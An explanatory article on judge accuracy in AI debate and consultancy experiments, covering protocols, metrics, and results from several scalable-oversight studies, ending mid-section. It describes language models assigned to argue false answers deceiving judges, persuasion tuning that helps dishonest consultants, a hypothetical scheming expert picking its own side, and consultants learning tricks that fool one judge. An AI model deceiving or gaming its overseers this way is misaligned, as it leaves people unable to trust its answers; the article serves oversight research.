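# Judge Accuracy in AI Debate and Consultancy Experiments

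## What is judge accuracy, and how is it computed?

Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which a judge picks the correct answer after hearing from one or more experts who know more than the judge. AI safety researchers use it to compare ways of supervising AI systems. Most often they compare debate, in which two experts argue for opposing answers, with consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one expert. Judges and experts can be people or large language models (LLMs).

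These experiments address scalable oversight, the problem of how people, or weaker models, can supervise AI systems that know or can do more than they do. Developers train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards outputs that people would rate highly. This works only as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) pointed out in *AI safety via debate* that a person may be unable to do so, even when the answer comes with an explanation, because its flaw is too subtle. Another AI system could point out the flaw, but the person would then have to judge that criticism, which may have flaws of its own. They proposed making this back-and-forth a game in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, each trying to win, until the dispute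 narrows to a point the judge can settle. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they left it to experiments to find out where that holds.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports judge accuracies from an experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Two debating programs saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time with six random pixels, and the true digit won on 88.9% of the images with pixels from a debate. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the classifier alone had to choose among ten digits, while in the debate it compared only the two that the programs had named (though the false digit was whichever one worked best for the lying program).

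### Why the questions have known answers

Debate is meant to help with questions that nobody can answer reliably without the AI, but accuracy can only be computed on questions whose answers are already known. Experimenters therefore use questions with known answers and hide from the judge both the answers and some information that the debaters have. Irving and colleagues suggested this information gap because AI systems in 2018 were weaker than people at most tasks, and described it as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more".

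*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) used QuALITY, a dataset of hard reading-comprehension questions about long stories. In this hidden-text task, the experts could read the story, which averaged about 27,700 characters. The judge had the question, two possible answers and, from the story, only the short quotes the experts chose to reveal. The stories were old science fiction, so general knowledge hardly helped. In 91% of the debates, the judge's starting probabilities were between 45% and 55%. The researchers could mark the verdicts because they kept only questions that every annotator with unlimited reading time had answered correctly.

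Known answers are also used to train judges. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman, who worked on that study, described a longer-term plan to train judges extensively in domains where someone can check the answer, then have them judge much harder ones. He called whether the skill carries over a big open question. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried a modest version of this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their human judges saw the correct answers to easier questions during training, but never to the hard questions used for the results. The researchers tuned their AI debaters to persuade the judge, which doesn't require known answers, and used the answers to measure the result.

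### The protocols, step by step

A protocol is the set of rules for who speaks, which answer they argue for, and what the judge sees. In Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge first reads the question and writes down a probability for each answer. Two debaters, randomly assigned to opposite answers, then write opening statements without seeing each other's. After that, the judge, debater A and debater B take turns. A debater can write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, and the interface highlights genuine quotes so that the judge can trust them. On each turn, the judge comments or asks questions, updates the probabilities, and decides whether to continue or stop.

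Khan and colleagues fixed the length of debates at three rounds, as did Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. In the standard debates of both studies, the two sides write at the same time in each round, and the judge reads the finished transcript before choosing an answer.

In consultancy, the judge talks to one expert, the consultant. The experimenters assign the consultant one of the two answers, the correct one half the time, and the consultant tries to persuade the judge of it. The judge does not know whether the assigned answer is correct. The judge can question the consultant between arguments, for instance by asking for a passage that would count against the consultant's answer, and picks either answer at the end. A consultant is called honest if assigned the correct answer and dishonest if assigned the wrong one.

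A debate has two experts and a consultancy has one, so if each expert had the same word limit, the judge would get twice as much text in a debate. Michael and colleagues therefore doubled the consultant's limits, and Khan and colleagues allowed consultants 300 words per argument and debaters 150. Kenton and colleagues prompted consultants and debaters alike for 150 words a turn, so their judges probably read more expert argument in a debate than in a consultancy.

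Two baselines involve no expert. In direct answering, the judge answers from the question and the two options, without seeing any hidden text. Khan and colleagues call this the naive judge and use it partly to check whether a model's training data included the stories. In direct reading, the judge reads the whole text and then answers. This gives only an approximate upper bound on what expert help could achieve, since a good debater might point out a passage that the judge would have missed when reading alone.

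Michael and colleagues estimated the ceiling without running direct reading. They had the debaters, who knew the stories, rate how correct the official answer was on a five-point scale. Counting each middle rating as half a correct answer, they arrived at about 92.5%. For questions with no hidden text, such as mathematics problems, direct answering is the only baseline.

### Why the consultant gets the wrong answer half the time

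Michael and colleagues wanted consultancy to start from the same odds as debate. In a debate, each answer has an advocate, so the judge learns nothing from the mere fact that someone is arguing for it. If a consultant argued for the correct answer 90% of the time, a judge who always agreed would score 90% without weighing the arguments, and that score could not be usefully compared with one from a debate. If the consultant argues for the correct answer only half the time, the same judge scores 50%, as they would by guessing, because they are right only when the consultant is honest.

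They also wanted to imitate the worst case of RLHF. If raters cannot distinguish true answers from false ones, training rewards answers that merely sound true. A model can then learn to mislead without being instructed to, much as it can learn sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Consultancy explicitly requires such behaviour in half of the cases. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a real model trained with RLHF may well be right more than half the time, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that the even split makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat.

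Some balance of this kind is necessary when accuracy is reported as a plain percentage. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), judges marked a single proposed answer as correct or incorrect, and correct and incorrect answers were not equally common. In one pairing, the stronger model solved about 74% of the programming problems by itself, so a judge who approved every answer would have been right roughly 74% of the time. The paper instead reports macro-F1, which averages a score for "correct" verdicts and a score for "incorrect" verdicts, each reflecting both misses and false alarms.

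### From verdicts to a percentage

For debate, Khan and colleagues define judge accuracy as the accuracy over debates between two copies of the same model:

accuracy in debate = questions the judge gets right ÷ all questions

Using the same model on both sides prevents a difference in general skill between the debaters from deciding the outcome. For consultancy they take the mean of two accuracies:

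accuracy in consultancy = ½ × (accuracy with the honest consultant + accuracy with the dishonest consultant)

A model judge can judge every question twice, once with the consultant arguing for the correct answer and once for an incorrect one, because it keeps no memory of the earlier run. A person would remember the first run, so for human judges Khan and colleagues chose the consultant's side at random each time. They deliberately did not give each judge an exactly even split, because a judge who knew about the split and had agreed with the first several consultants would have had reason to distrust the next ones.

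Judges often give probabilities, which are then converted into right or wrong verdicts. The human judges in this study divided 100% between the two answers in steps of five percentage points, with a maximum of 95% for either, and the answer with the higher probability counted as the verdict. The interface did not accept 50%, so ties were impossible. A judge who put 55% on the correct answer was therefore scored the same as one who put 95% on it, while a judge who put 45% on it was scored as wrong.

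Accuracy does not reflect the judge's confidence or how many times the judge chose to continue. Michael and colleagues included both in a separate score for the judge, log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability on the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge continued. Leaving *t* aside, a probability of 95% scores −0.07, 55% scores −0.86 and 5% scores −4.3. Judges score best on average by reporting what they really believe, and confident mistakes lower the score the most.

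When a question has two options and one correct answer, chance accuracy is 50%. QuALITY questions originally have four options. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues kept the correct one and the wrong one that annotators had most often marked as the best distractor. Kenton and colleagues used nine tasks and generally drew the wrong option at random when they cut a multiple-choice question down to two. The choice of wrong option doesn't change chance accuracy, but it does affect the accuracy of a judge who goes by plausibility, which is a reason for caution in comparing raw accuracies across datasets.

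The order of the answers can also distort measured accuracy, because language models acting as judges tend to favour the answer in a certain position. If the correct answer always came first, a judge that favours first answers would look more accurate than it is. Khan and colleagues had their model judges read every debate twice, with the answers and arguments swapped the second time, so that a judge that always picks the first answer scores exactly 50%. Even GPT-4-Turbo, their strongest judge, sometimes reversed its verdict after a swap while staying more than 98% confident.

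Kenton and colleagues found that using both answer orders made no significant difference to mean accuracy, and concluded that randomising the order is enough. This is compatible with the earlier study's finding because, according to Kenton and colleagues, that study's single-order runs always put the correct answer first, and their own did not.

### An example with 100 questions

In a hypothetical experiment with 100 questions, the judge picks the correct answer in 80 of the debates, so judge accuracy for debate is 80%. The experimenters also run consultancy twice on each question, once with an honest consultant and once with a dishonest one. The judge is right on 90 questions with the honest consultant and 50 with the dishonest one, so judge accuracy for consultancy is (90% + 50%) ÷ 2 = 70%.

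That average can hide how often the dishonest consultant fools the judge. A judge who scored 70% with each consultant would also average 70%, but the dishonest consultant would have fooled that judge on 30 questions instead of 50. The method of averaging also matters. If a coin flip had decided the consultant's side and produced 55 honest and 45 dishonest consultancies, the first judge would have been right in about 72% of them overall, but the mean of the two rates would still be 70%.

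A different set of 100 questions would have given somewhat different counts. The standard error of a proportion *p* over *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the debate figure this is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 72% to 88%. If all the verdicts are independent, the standard error is about 3 points for the consultancy figure and about 5 for the difference between the protocols. A 10-point lead on 100 questions is therefore only just significant at the usual 5% level. Judging every debate a second time in swapped order adds less precision than doubling the number of questions would, because two verdicts on the same question tend to agree. Kenton and colleagues average each such pair before computing confidence intervals.

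An accuracy of 80% is worth more if the judge alone would have managed 50% than if the judge alone would have managed 75%. Khan and colleagues therefore also report what they call the performance gap recovered, a measure from earlier work on weak models supervising strong ones. It is the share of the gap between the two baselines that a protocol closes:

share of the gap closed = (protocol − direct answering) ÷ (direct reading − direct answering)

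If the judge in the example scores 50% by direct answering and 90% by direct reading, debate closes (80 − 50) ÷ (90 − 50) = 75% of the gap and consultancy closes 50%. If the judge had instead scored 70% by direct answering, the same debates would have closed 50% of the gap and the consultancies none. A negative share means that the judge would have done better without the experts.

The ratio becomes imprecise when the baselines are close together. The debate figure's 4-point standard error becomes 10 percentage points in the ratio when the baselines are 40 points apart, and 40 percentage points when they are 10 points apart. If there is no hidden text, experimenters must choose another ceiling before they can compute the ratio.

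## What did the three main studies find?

In the first experiments with debate on QuALITY, the debates did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* and *Two-turn debate doesn't help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions*, both from 2022, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people argue for opposing answers in one or two turns. The judges could also skim the story for 90 seconds.

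Michael and colleagues, who got a positive result a year later, point to several differences. Their debates had no fixed length, so a debater always had to allow for another rebuttal, and their judges could ask questions. Their judges also never saw the story, whereas the earlier judges could skim it for 90 seconds and may have learned more from that than from the arguments. Later results favour this last explanation. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters, and neither they nor Kenton and colleagues found that more rounds of debate made model judges more accurate.

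These three studies used language models from 2023 and 2024. Models of late 2026 are far more capable, so the results for model debaters and judges describe the earlier models.

### People as experts

Between February and August 2023, Michael and colleagues collected 413 debates and consultancies, all with human judges. Nineteen people served as both experts and judges, twelve of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team. When the experts were people, judges picked the correct answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a significant difference (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 played the experts, judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies, with no detectable difference between the two. Judges' accuracy in human debates was 8.5 percentage points below the estimated ceiling of 92.5%.

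Human debates were also shorter than human consultancies, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0, and they revealed less of the story (3.5% against 5.8%). So the judges' advantage in debate did not come from reading more of the text. The researchers think an opponent makes a debater's claims more informative. If someone who has read the story cannot refute a claim, the judge has some reason to believe it even without a quote.

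Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. When GPT-4 was the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer but only 74% if it argued for the right one. GPT-4 lied badly, and a judge who caught it in a lie knew which answer to choose. When it argued for the right answer, judges might still suspect a lie. GPT-4 was also a poor debater. It seldom engaged with its opponent's points, and 35% of the text it quoted had appeared earlier in the same debate, compared with 3% for human debaters.

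The 10-point gap between human debate and human consultancy is less secure than its p-value suggests. The test assumes independent sessions, but the researchers drew several questions from each story and sometimes ran several debates on one question. They also introduced consultancy only in June 2023, when the pool of participants had changed and had more practice with debates than with consultancies. When they used a statistical model to account for differences between judges, the gap was only just significant (p = 0.0487). Those differences were large, and the two best judges made no mistakes in the 36 human debates they judged between them.

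The researchers also read the sessions that judges got wrong. In 52% of the incorrect consultancies with human experts, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the incorrect debates with human experts, the honest debater had failed to make good use of evidence in the story. The researchers therefore expected more skilled experts to make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. The results were consistent with this: accuracy was higher with human experts than with GPT-4 in debate (84% vs. 78%) and lower in consultancy (74% vs. 80%). However, neither difference was statistically significant, and each error percentage is based on only about 25 sessions.

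### Above chance in accuracy, below a coin flip in score

Judges were right more than half the time in all four conditions. Their score was log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, so a judge who put 50% on each answer and stopped at once would get log₂(0.5) = −1. Only human debate averaged higher than that, at −0.89. The other averages were −1.16 for GPT-4 consultancy, −1.20 for GPT-4 debate and −1.24 for human consultancy.

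The penalty for continuing explains part of this. Human consultancies averaged four rounds, which lowers the score by up to 0.2. Overconfidence also lowers the score. A judge who is right 74% of the time and always reports 74% confidence averages −0.83 before the penalty. If the same judge always reported 95%, the average would be 0.74 × (−0.07) + 0.26 × (−4.32), or about −1.18.

The judges showed this kind of overconfidence. In every condition, those who reported a probability of 90% or more were right less often than they thought. Even in human debates, judges who were at least 95% confident in their verdicts were right only 88% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy in the final verdicts was 11 percentage points for human debate and 16 or 17 for the other conditions. So after human consultancies, judges had the right answer 74% of the time, but their probabilities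 were little better than a guess.

### Models tuned to persuade

Khan and colleagues used language models as the experts. In their main experiments, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 candidate arguments at each turn, and another copy of the model, which could not see the story, picked the most persuasive one. This method, called best-of-16 sampling, is a substitute for training a model to win that takes less compute. The strongest model judge was also GPT-4-Turbo, so it differed from the experts only in not having the story. Twenty-one people also judged, giving 953 verdicts on 47 questions.

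The table sets their results beside those of the 2023 study.

| Experts and judges | Debate | Consultancy | Direct answering | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts, human judges (2023) | 84% | 74% | not run | about 92.5% |
| GPT-4 experts, human judges (2023) | 78% | 80% | not run | about 92.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo experts, model judge (2024) | 76% | 54% | 48% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo experts, human judges (2024) | 88% | 78% | 60% | at least 89% |

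The 92.5% ceilings match by coincidence. The 2023 figure is an estimate from debaters' ratings, while the 2024 figure is the model judge's measured accuracy when it could read the story. For the model judge, debate closed (76 − 48) ÷ (92.5 − 48) = 63% of the gap between answering with no help and answering with the story, and consultancy closed 13%. These figures come from 47 questions, so the debate accuracy has a standard error of about 6 points. On a set of 400 questions, Khan and colleagues report that debate again beat consultancy and closed 60% of the gap.

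The share of the gap closed is less certain for human judges. The 89% ceiling is the accuracy of people who read the stories when the dataset was made, and it is probably too low for the clearer questions used here. If the true ceiling lies between 89% and 100%, debate closed 70% to 97% of the gap and consultancy closed 45% to 62%. The 60% for direct answering is also rough, because it comes from a separate experiment with 24 questions. Debate's lead over consultancy is more certain, since it was significant both when judges read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could question the experts (p = 0.048).

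Better models alone do not explain the contrast with the earlier GPT-4 result. In a pilot experiment with the same version of GPT-4 that Michael and colleagues used, and without best-of-16 sampling, human judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Differences in prompts and format may therefore have contributed.

Verified quotes accounted for much of the judge's accuracy. The model judge was most accurate when it saw only quotes, less accurate with both quotes and arguments, and least accurate with only arguments. The dishonest side could mislead more easily in free text. Khan and colleagues accept that their results apply only where debaters can show the judge verified evidence, because without it a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is correct.

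### Why persuasiveness helped debate and hurt consultancy

Persuasiveness here means how often the judge picks an expert's answer. Khan and colleagues ran a tournament of 20 debaters built from GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo and two versions of Claude. Some used best-of-*N* sampling, and some revised their draft arguments after a model criticised them. Each debater met four opponents, mostly of similar strength, and both debaters in each pair argued both sides of the questions so that neither gained from being assigned the easier answer.

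The researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, the system familiar from chess, in which the difference between two ratings predicts who wins:

expected win rate of debater 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁) ÷ 400))

Equal ratings predict a 50% win rate, and a 200-point lead predicts 76%. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling is rated 141, about 200 points above GPT-3.5-Turbo with the same sampling, which is rated −60. The rating of plain Claude 2.1 is set at zero.

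They also gave each debater one rating for arguing the correct answer and another for arguing the wrong one. Debaters were more persuasive on the correct side, and this advantage grew with their overall rating. When each debater argued against a copy of itself on a separate set of 400 questions, the judge was more accurate with the higher-rated debaters. If greater skill had helped both sides equally, accuracy probably would not have risen. One likely reason skill helped the correct side more is that stronger debaters used more verified quotes, and the story usually offers better quotes for the correct answer.

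Consultancy went the other way. Since the judge is right when an honest consultant wins and wrong when a dishonest one does, accuracy depends on the difference between their win rates:

accuracy in consultancy = ½ + ½ × (honest win rate − dishonest win rate)

Best-of-*N* sampling helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones, which lowers judge accuracy even when both become more persuasive. For example, if an honest consultant wins 90% of the time and a dishonest one 40%, accuracy is 75%, assuming equal numbers of each. If better arguments raise those rates to 95% and 60%, accuracy drops to 67.5%. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at defending correct answers and poor at defending wrong ones, so the dishonest side had more room to improve.

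In a debate, the opponent improves as well and can quote the passages that a dishonest consultant would leave out. The human judges' mistakes fit this account. In 74% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge could not extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 67% of the debates they got wrong, the honest debater had chosen its quotes poorly, which a stronger debater might avoid.

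One reason for caution is that models told to defend a wrong answer sometimes conceded, which gave the judge the correct answer and inflated accuracy. The researchers therefore tuned their prompts for persuasiveness instead of accuracy, which reduced concessions but may not have eliminated them. Another reason is that ratings from model judges only loosely predicted human verdicts. Human judges had very similar accuracy with two weaker debaters, rated 79 and −60, and were less accurate with either than with GPT-4-Turbo.

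### What confidence adds

Human judges in this study were less accurate when they reported lower confidence. When Khan and colleagues dropped debate verdicts with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions, and accuracy rose from 88% to 94%. This implies that judges were right on about 77% of the dropped questions, despite reporting less than 75% confidence in each. They were underconfident, whereas GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident when it judged the same transcripts.

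Debate remained more accurate than consultancy at every confidence threshold. Someone using debate to label data could keep only the confident judgements and get a smaller, more reliable set of labels, but this would leave about a third of the questions unanswered, probably including many of the hardest. They could also combine several people's judgements of the same question, weighted by confidence, which raised accuracy in debate to between 95% and 98%.

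### Beyond one dataset

Kenton and colleagues tested whether these findings extend beyond QuALITY, using nine tasks and 128 questions from each. Three tasks hid a text from the judge: yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, graduate-level science questions for which only the experts saw a written explanation, and QuALITY itself. In the other six, the judge saw everything the experts saw. These covered exam questions, the same science questions without the explanation, school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions, and questions with images.

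Gemini 1.5 Pro played the experts, and four models of equal or lesser ability were the judges. In some runs the experts were assigned a side, and in others they chose one. When sides were assigned, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy across the tasks. The evidence is weakest for the image task, because only one model could judge it and the paper's main text and appendix disagree on whether the difference was significant.

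The comparison with direct answering, where judges answered alone, was less favourable to debate. The next table shows the results for the eight text-only tasks.

| Judge | Hidden text | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | no better | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better | better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | better | no significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, same as the experts | better | worse |

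Every judge was most accurate when reading the text directly, even on hidden-text tasks. On the image task, accuracy did not differ significantly between debate and direct answering (p = 0.11).

Kenton and colleagues regard GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as the most informative judges on tasks where the judge can see the whole problem. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the debates, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had no stronger expert to learn from. Of the two informative judges, one showed a small gain and the other had an inconclusive result. Khan and colleagues had earlier found no improvement when Claude 2 judged debates between GPT-4 debaters on general-knowledge exam questions. A judge has to rely on the debaters when the text is hidden, but may do as well with its own knowledge when it can see the whole problem.

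Another possible explanation is that the models had little practice at judging. Kenton and colleagues suspect that ordinary training prepares models to answer questions directly more than to weigh a debate. They read 24 mistaken verdicts by the strongest judge and found some support for this. In 11 of the 12 from the formal logic task, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument. The judge was the main weakness on this task, whereas on QuALITY it had been the honest debater's choice of evidence. Of the 12 mistakes on common misconceptions, six involved ambiguous questions that the dishonest debater could interpret in its own favour.

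The link between persuasiveness and accuracy was weaker too. In a tournament where five debaters gave only opening arguments, all five were more persuasive on the correct side. On hidden-text tasks, higher-rated debaters led to somewhat higher judge accuracy, and the correct side's advantage seemed to grow slightly with rating. On tasks without hidden text, debaters' ratings differed less, accuracy changed little, and the correct side's advantage showed no clear trend. Picking the most persuasive of four arguments raised a debater's rating but did not significantly raise judge accuracy. Kenton and colleagues call this a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method, because this selection is meant to imitate training.

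## Is beating consultancy a fair test?

In ordinary consultancy, the judge hears only the case for the wrong answer on half of the questions, whereas in debate the judge always hears both cases. Debate could therefore beat consultancy even if the debaters never responded to each other. Kenton and colleagues concede that this probably makes consultancy "a weak baseline to beat". They would have considered a clear lead over direct answering, or even parity with direct reading, strong evidence for debate, but overall they found neither.

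The 100-question example shows how much depends on the even split. The judge was right in 80% of the debates, with 90% of the honest consultants and with 50% of the dishonest ones, so consultancy averaged 70%. Suppose the consultant now chooses which answer to argue for, and chooses correctly on 88 of the 100 questions. If the judge's two rates stay the same, accuracy becomes:

0.88 × 90% + 0.12 × 50% ≈ 85%

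A judge who always agrees with this consultant scores 88%. Both figures beat debate's 80%, although the judge is no better than before at telling a good argument from a bad one. With these rates, the judge is more accurate in consultancy than in debate once the consultant is right more than 75% of the time. Above 83%, the judge would be more accurate by always agreeing with the consultant.

The assumption that the two rates stay fixed may not hold. A judge who knows that the consultant is usually right will probably agree more often, which raises the first rate and lowers the second. Questions that a capable consultant gets wrong are also likely to be harder than average, and a consultant that believes its wrong answer may defend it better than one that is only following instructions.

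### Letting the consultant choose

In March 2024, Fabien Roger's post *Open consultancy* proposed a harder baseline. The expert picks an answer and justifies it, and the judge estimates the probability that the answer is correct. That probability is the expert's reward in training. After training, the expert's choice is the final answer. Roger argued that researchers should use this baseline instead of ordinary consultancy and, because it is simpler than debate, should check that any debate protocol they study does better. Open consultancy also resembles ordinary RLHF, in which the model chooses what to say.

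Roger argues that training limits what an untrusted model can get away with when it chooses its own side, even if it might be scheming (pretending to cooperate while it pursues other goals). Let *c*(true) be how convincing the model can make the true answer, and *c*(false) how convincing it can make the false one. If *c*(true) is higher, the model gets more reward by arguing for the truth, whatever its motives. If *c*(true) is not higher, ordinary consultancy does no better than chance either.

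Roger also described cases in which open consultancy would beat debate, including one where the judge's reactions are very noisy. The convincingness of each answer is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the mean is ε for the true answer and −ε for the false one. In a debate, the judge picks whichever answer turns out more convincing. If ε is a tenth of σ, the judge is right about 56% of the time. An expert that cannot predict the noise does best on average by always arguing for the true answer, so open consultancy is right every time.

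In open consultancy, the expert can also work through a problem before it commits to an answer. A debater with an assigned answer has little use for a long calculation that may contradict that answer. Roger gave open consultancy a 70% chance of beating both ordinary consultancy and debate on QuALITY if the expert was trained with reinforcement learning. He put the chance at 50% for graduate-level science questions.

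Akbir Khan, the first author of the 2024 study of persuasive debaters, argued that how convincing an argument is depends on the judge and the protocol, so it shouldn't be treated as a fixed property of the argument. Khan said he could write plausible cases both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a non-expert who saw only one of them might accept either. In a debate the judge has to choose between the two answers, so their probabilities add up to 1. In consultancy the judge hears only one side, so the probabilities need not add up to 1, and nothing guarantees that the true answer is the more convincing one. When it isn't, a scheming expert that picks its own side can argue for the wrong answer every time, which random assignment at least prevents.

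This objection also applies to the noisy-judge model, which assumes that placing two arguments side by side changes nothing. Khan expected most of debate's benefit to come from that comparison. Roger agreed that debate would probably work better with very capable AI systems, but considered it an empirical question when this starts to matter and for which tasks. He also weakened "always" to "usually" in his claim that open consultancy is more effective than the ordinary kind. Their disagreement is partly about the setting. Khan thought open consultancy was a better baseline for AI control, where the main worry is a model that deliberately misbehaves, than for scalable oversight, where it is a judge who knows too little.

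A member of the 2023 team replied to the same post that the team meant the even split only as a way to compare protocols from equal odds, not as a practical way to get answers. The team member added that debaters can choose their answers too. If winning debates earns a reward, a model in training should learn to propose the answer most likely to win. The fair comparison is therefore between open consultancy and open debate, or between the assigned versions of both. Roger accepted that ordinary consultancy makes sense for finding out how debate works, but he still wanted debate compared with the strongest alternative when deciding how best to use an untrusted expert. Elasky and colleagues later used a consultancy baseline that never forces the consultant to defend a false answer.

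### When the expert picks its own side

Kenton and colleagues compared the two open protocols without running new sessions. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, their expert model, each question directly and treated its reply as its chosen answer. For open consultancy, they kept only the consultancies where the consultant had been assigned that answer. For open debate, they reused the existing debates and labelled the debater defending that answer the protagonist. The judge saw the same transcripts as before, so its accuracy in open debate was almost the same as in ordinary debate.

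The first version of these results contained an error. Roger noticed that weak judges seemed to score lower in open consultancy than they would have by trusting the consultant. The researchers checked their code and found that it had selected transcripts based on the weak judge's direct answers instead of the expert's. They published corrected results in July 2024, and accuracy in open consultancy rose.

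In the corrected results, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate on hidden-text tasks, and about equally accurate on the others. On every task, judges agreed with the expert's choice at least as often in open consultancy as in open debate. But they agreed with the consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, judges were far more likely to notice when the expert had chosen the wrong answer, but somewhat less accurate when the expert was right.

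Overall accuracy hides this because a capable expert is usually right. In the example with 88 correct choices, the judge's response to the 12 wrong ones can change overall accuracy by at most 12 points. But those 12 matter most in training, because if the judge approves a wrong answer that the expert already believes, the reward reinforces the mistake. Roger saw open consultancy as a way to find out what a model believes, and didn't expect it to catch the model's mistakes. Someone who trusts the model's knowledge but doubts its honesty could therefore prefer open consultancy, while someone who also doubts its knowledge needs a protocol that exposes errors.

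This experiment did not test Roger's proposal, because nobody trained the consultant to be convincing. It therefore does not show whether a trained consultant would keep arguing for what it believes or gradually shift to whatever is easiest to defend.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison in *Confirmation bias*, with human judges who knew that the model was usually right. They gave 192 people four questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of the constructed language Lojban. The model's direct answer was correct on three of the four, so a person who always deferred to it would score 75%. People who only talked with the model scored 69%, significantly below 75%. Those who first read the model's arguments for both answers scored 73%, which was not significantly different from 75%.

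The two groups did not differ significantly in how much their accuracy improved. But on the questions the model got wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate (p < 0.001), although the researchers had not planned this test. This pattern resembles Kenton and colleagues' results, even though the arguments for the two answers did not respond to each other.

### How much does rebuttal add?

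If hearing both sides is enough to explain debate's lead over consultancy, that lead is weak evidence that experts can usefully expose each other's errors. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, separated the two effects by testing two stronger forms of consultancy, again on QuALITY.

In ensembled consultancy, the judge evaluates each answer's consultant separately, and the researchers average the two judgements. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches together and gives one verdict. Neither consultant sees what the other wrote, so double consultancy is like a debate without rebuttal. The following table shows judge accuracy averaged over models from different stages of training.

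| Protocol | What the judge has to go on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Both sides, judged separately | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides, read together | 75% |
| Debate | Both sides, with a chance to rebut | 77% |

Debate beat single consultancy by 9 percentage points, but its lead fell to 2 points when the judge could read both sides together. Taken at face value, those 2 points are an upper estimate of what rebuttal added, because the debaters were also trained differently from the consultants. A gap this small is also hard to distinguish from chance. With 433 test questions, the standard error of a single accuracy near 76% is about 2 points, although averaging over several models and reusing the same questions makes the comparison somewhat more precise. Judges were as accurate with one-turn debates, which leave no room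 for rebuttal, as with two-turn debates.

These results strongly support the objection to the usual baseline, at least for QuALITY. A well-chosen quote in the opening speeches can settle many questions about a story, so Kenton and colleagues suspected that debaters on QuALITY gain little from pointing out each other's flaws. Rebuttal may matter more for a long proof or a computer program, which may contain an error that the judge would overlook unless someone pointed to it.

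Arnesen and colleagues also trained their debaters, which the three main studies had not done. They first trained a small open model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, on transcripts from the earlier human and GPT-4 debates. The model then debated copies of itself. On each of the trained side's turns, it wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. The reward for a speech was the judge's average confidence in that side at the end of the debates that followed from it, whether or not that side's answer was correct. Training made the model more likely to write the speech with the higher reward.

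The researchers trained the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, on human verdicts from the earlier studies. Without that training, it agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, though the consultant was right only half the time. Agreeing that often makes consultancy look worse than it needs to, so the training removed another unfair advantage for debate.

After self-play training, debaters won 67% of their debates against other versions of the model, up from 31%, and judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶). Consultants trained in a similar way also became more persuasive, but judges became no more accurate with them, even in double consultancy. After training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story. Consultants quoted less, though the trend was barely significant, and 98% of the material they quoted in their second speeches was repeated from their first.

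The researchers then showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which they had not trained as a judge. The debaters' win rates with GPT-4o and with the trained judge were almost perfectly correlated (0.98), but the correlation for consultants was only 0.51. The consultants had apparently learned tricks that worked on one judge. So an opponent may matter more during training than in any single debate, because repetition and unsupported claims are less likely to win when the judge can compare them with a better case. The evidence is indirect, since the researchers trained consultants only in single consultancy and did not test whether consultants trained in pairs, with the judge reading both, would have improved as the debaters did.

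### Measuring the reward for honesty

Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for comparing protocols. They illustrate this with a protocol, OpenTrust, in which the expert chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to argue for on school arithmetic problems, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would be more than 90% accurate on these problems without any oversight.

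They propose measuring how much more an expert gains by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. They call this the agent score difference:

agent score difference = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

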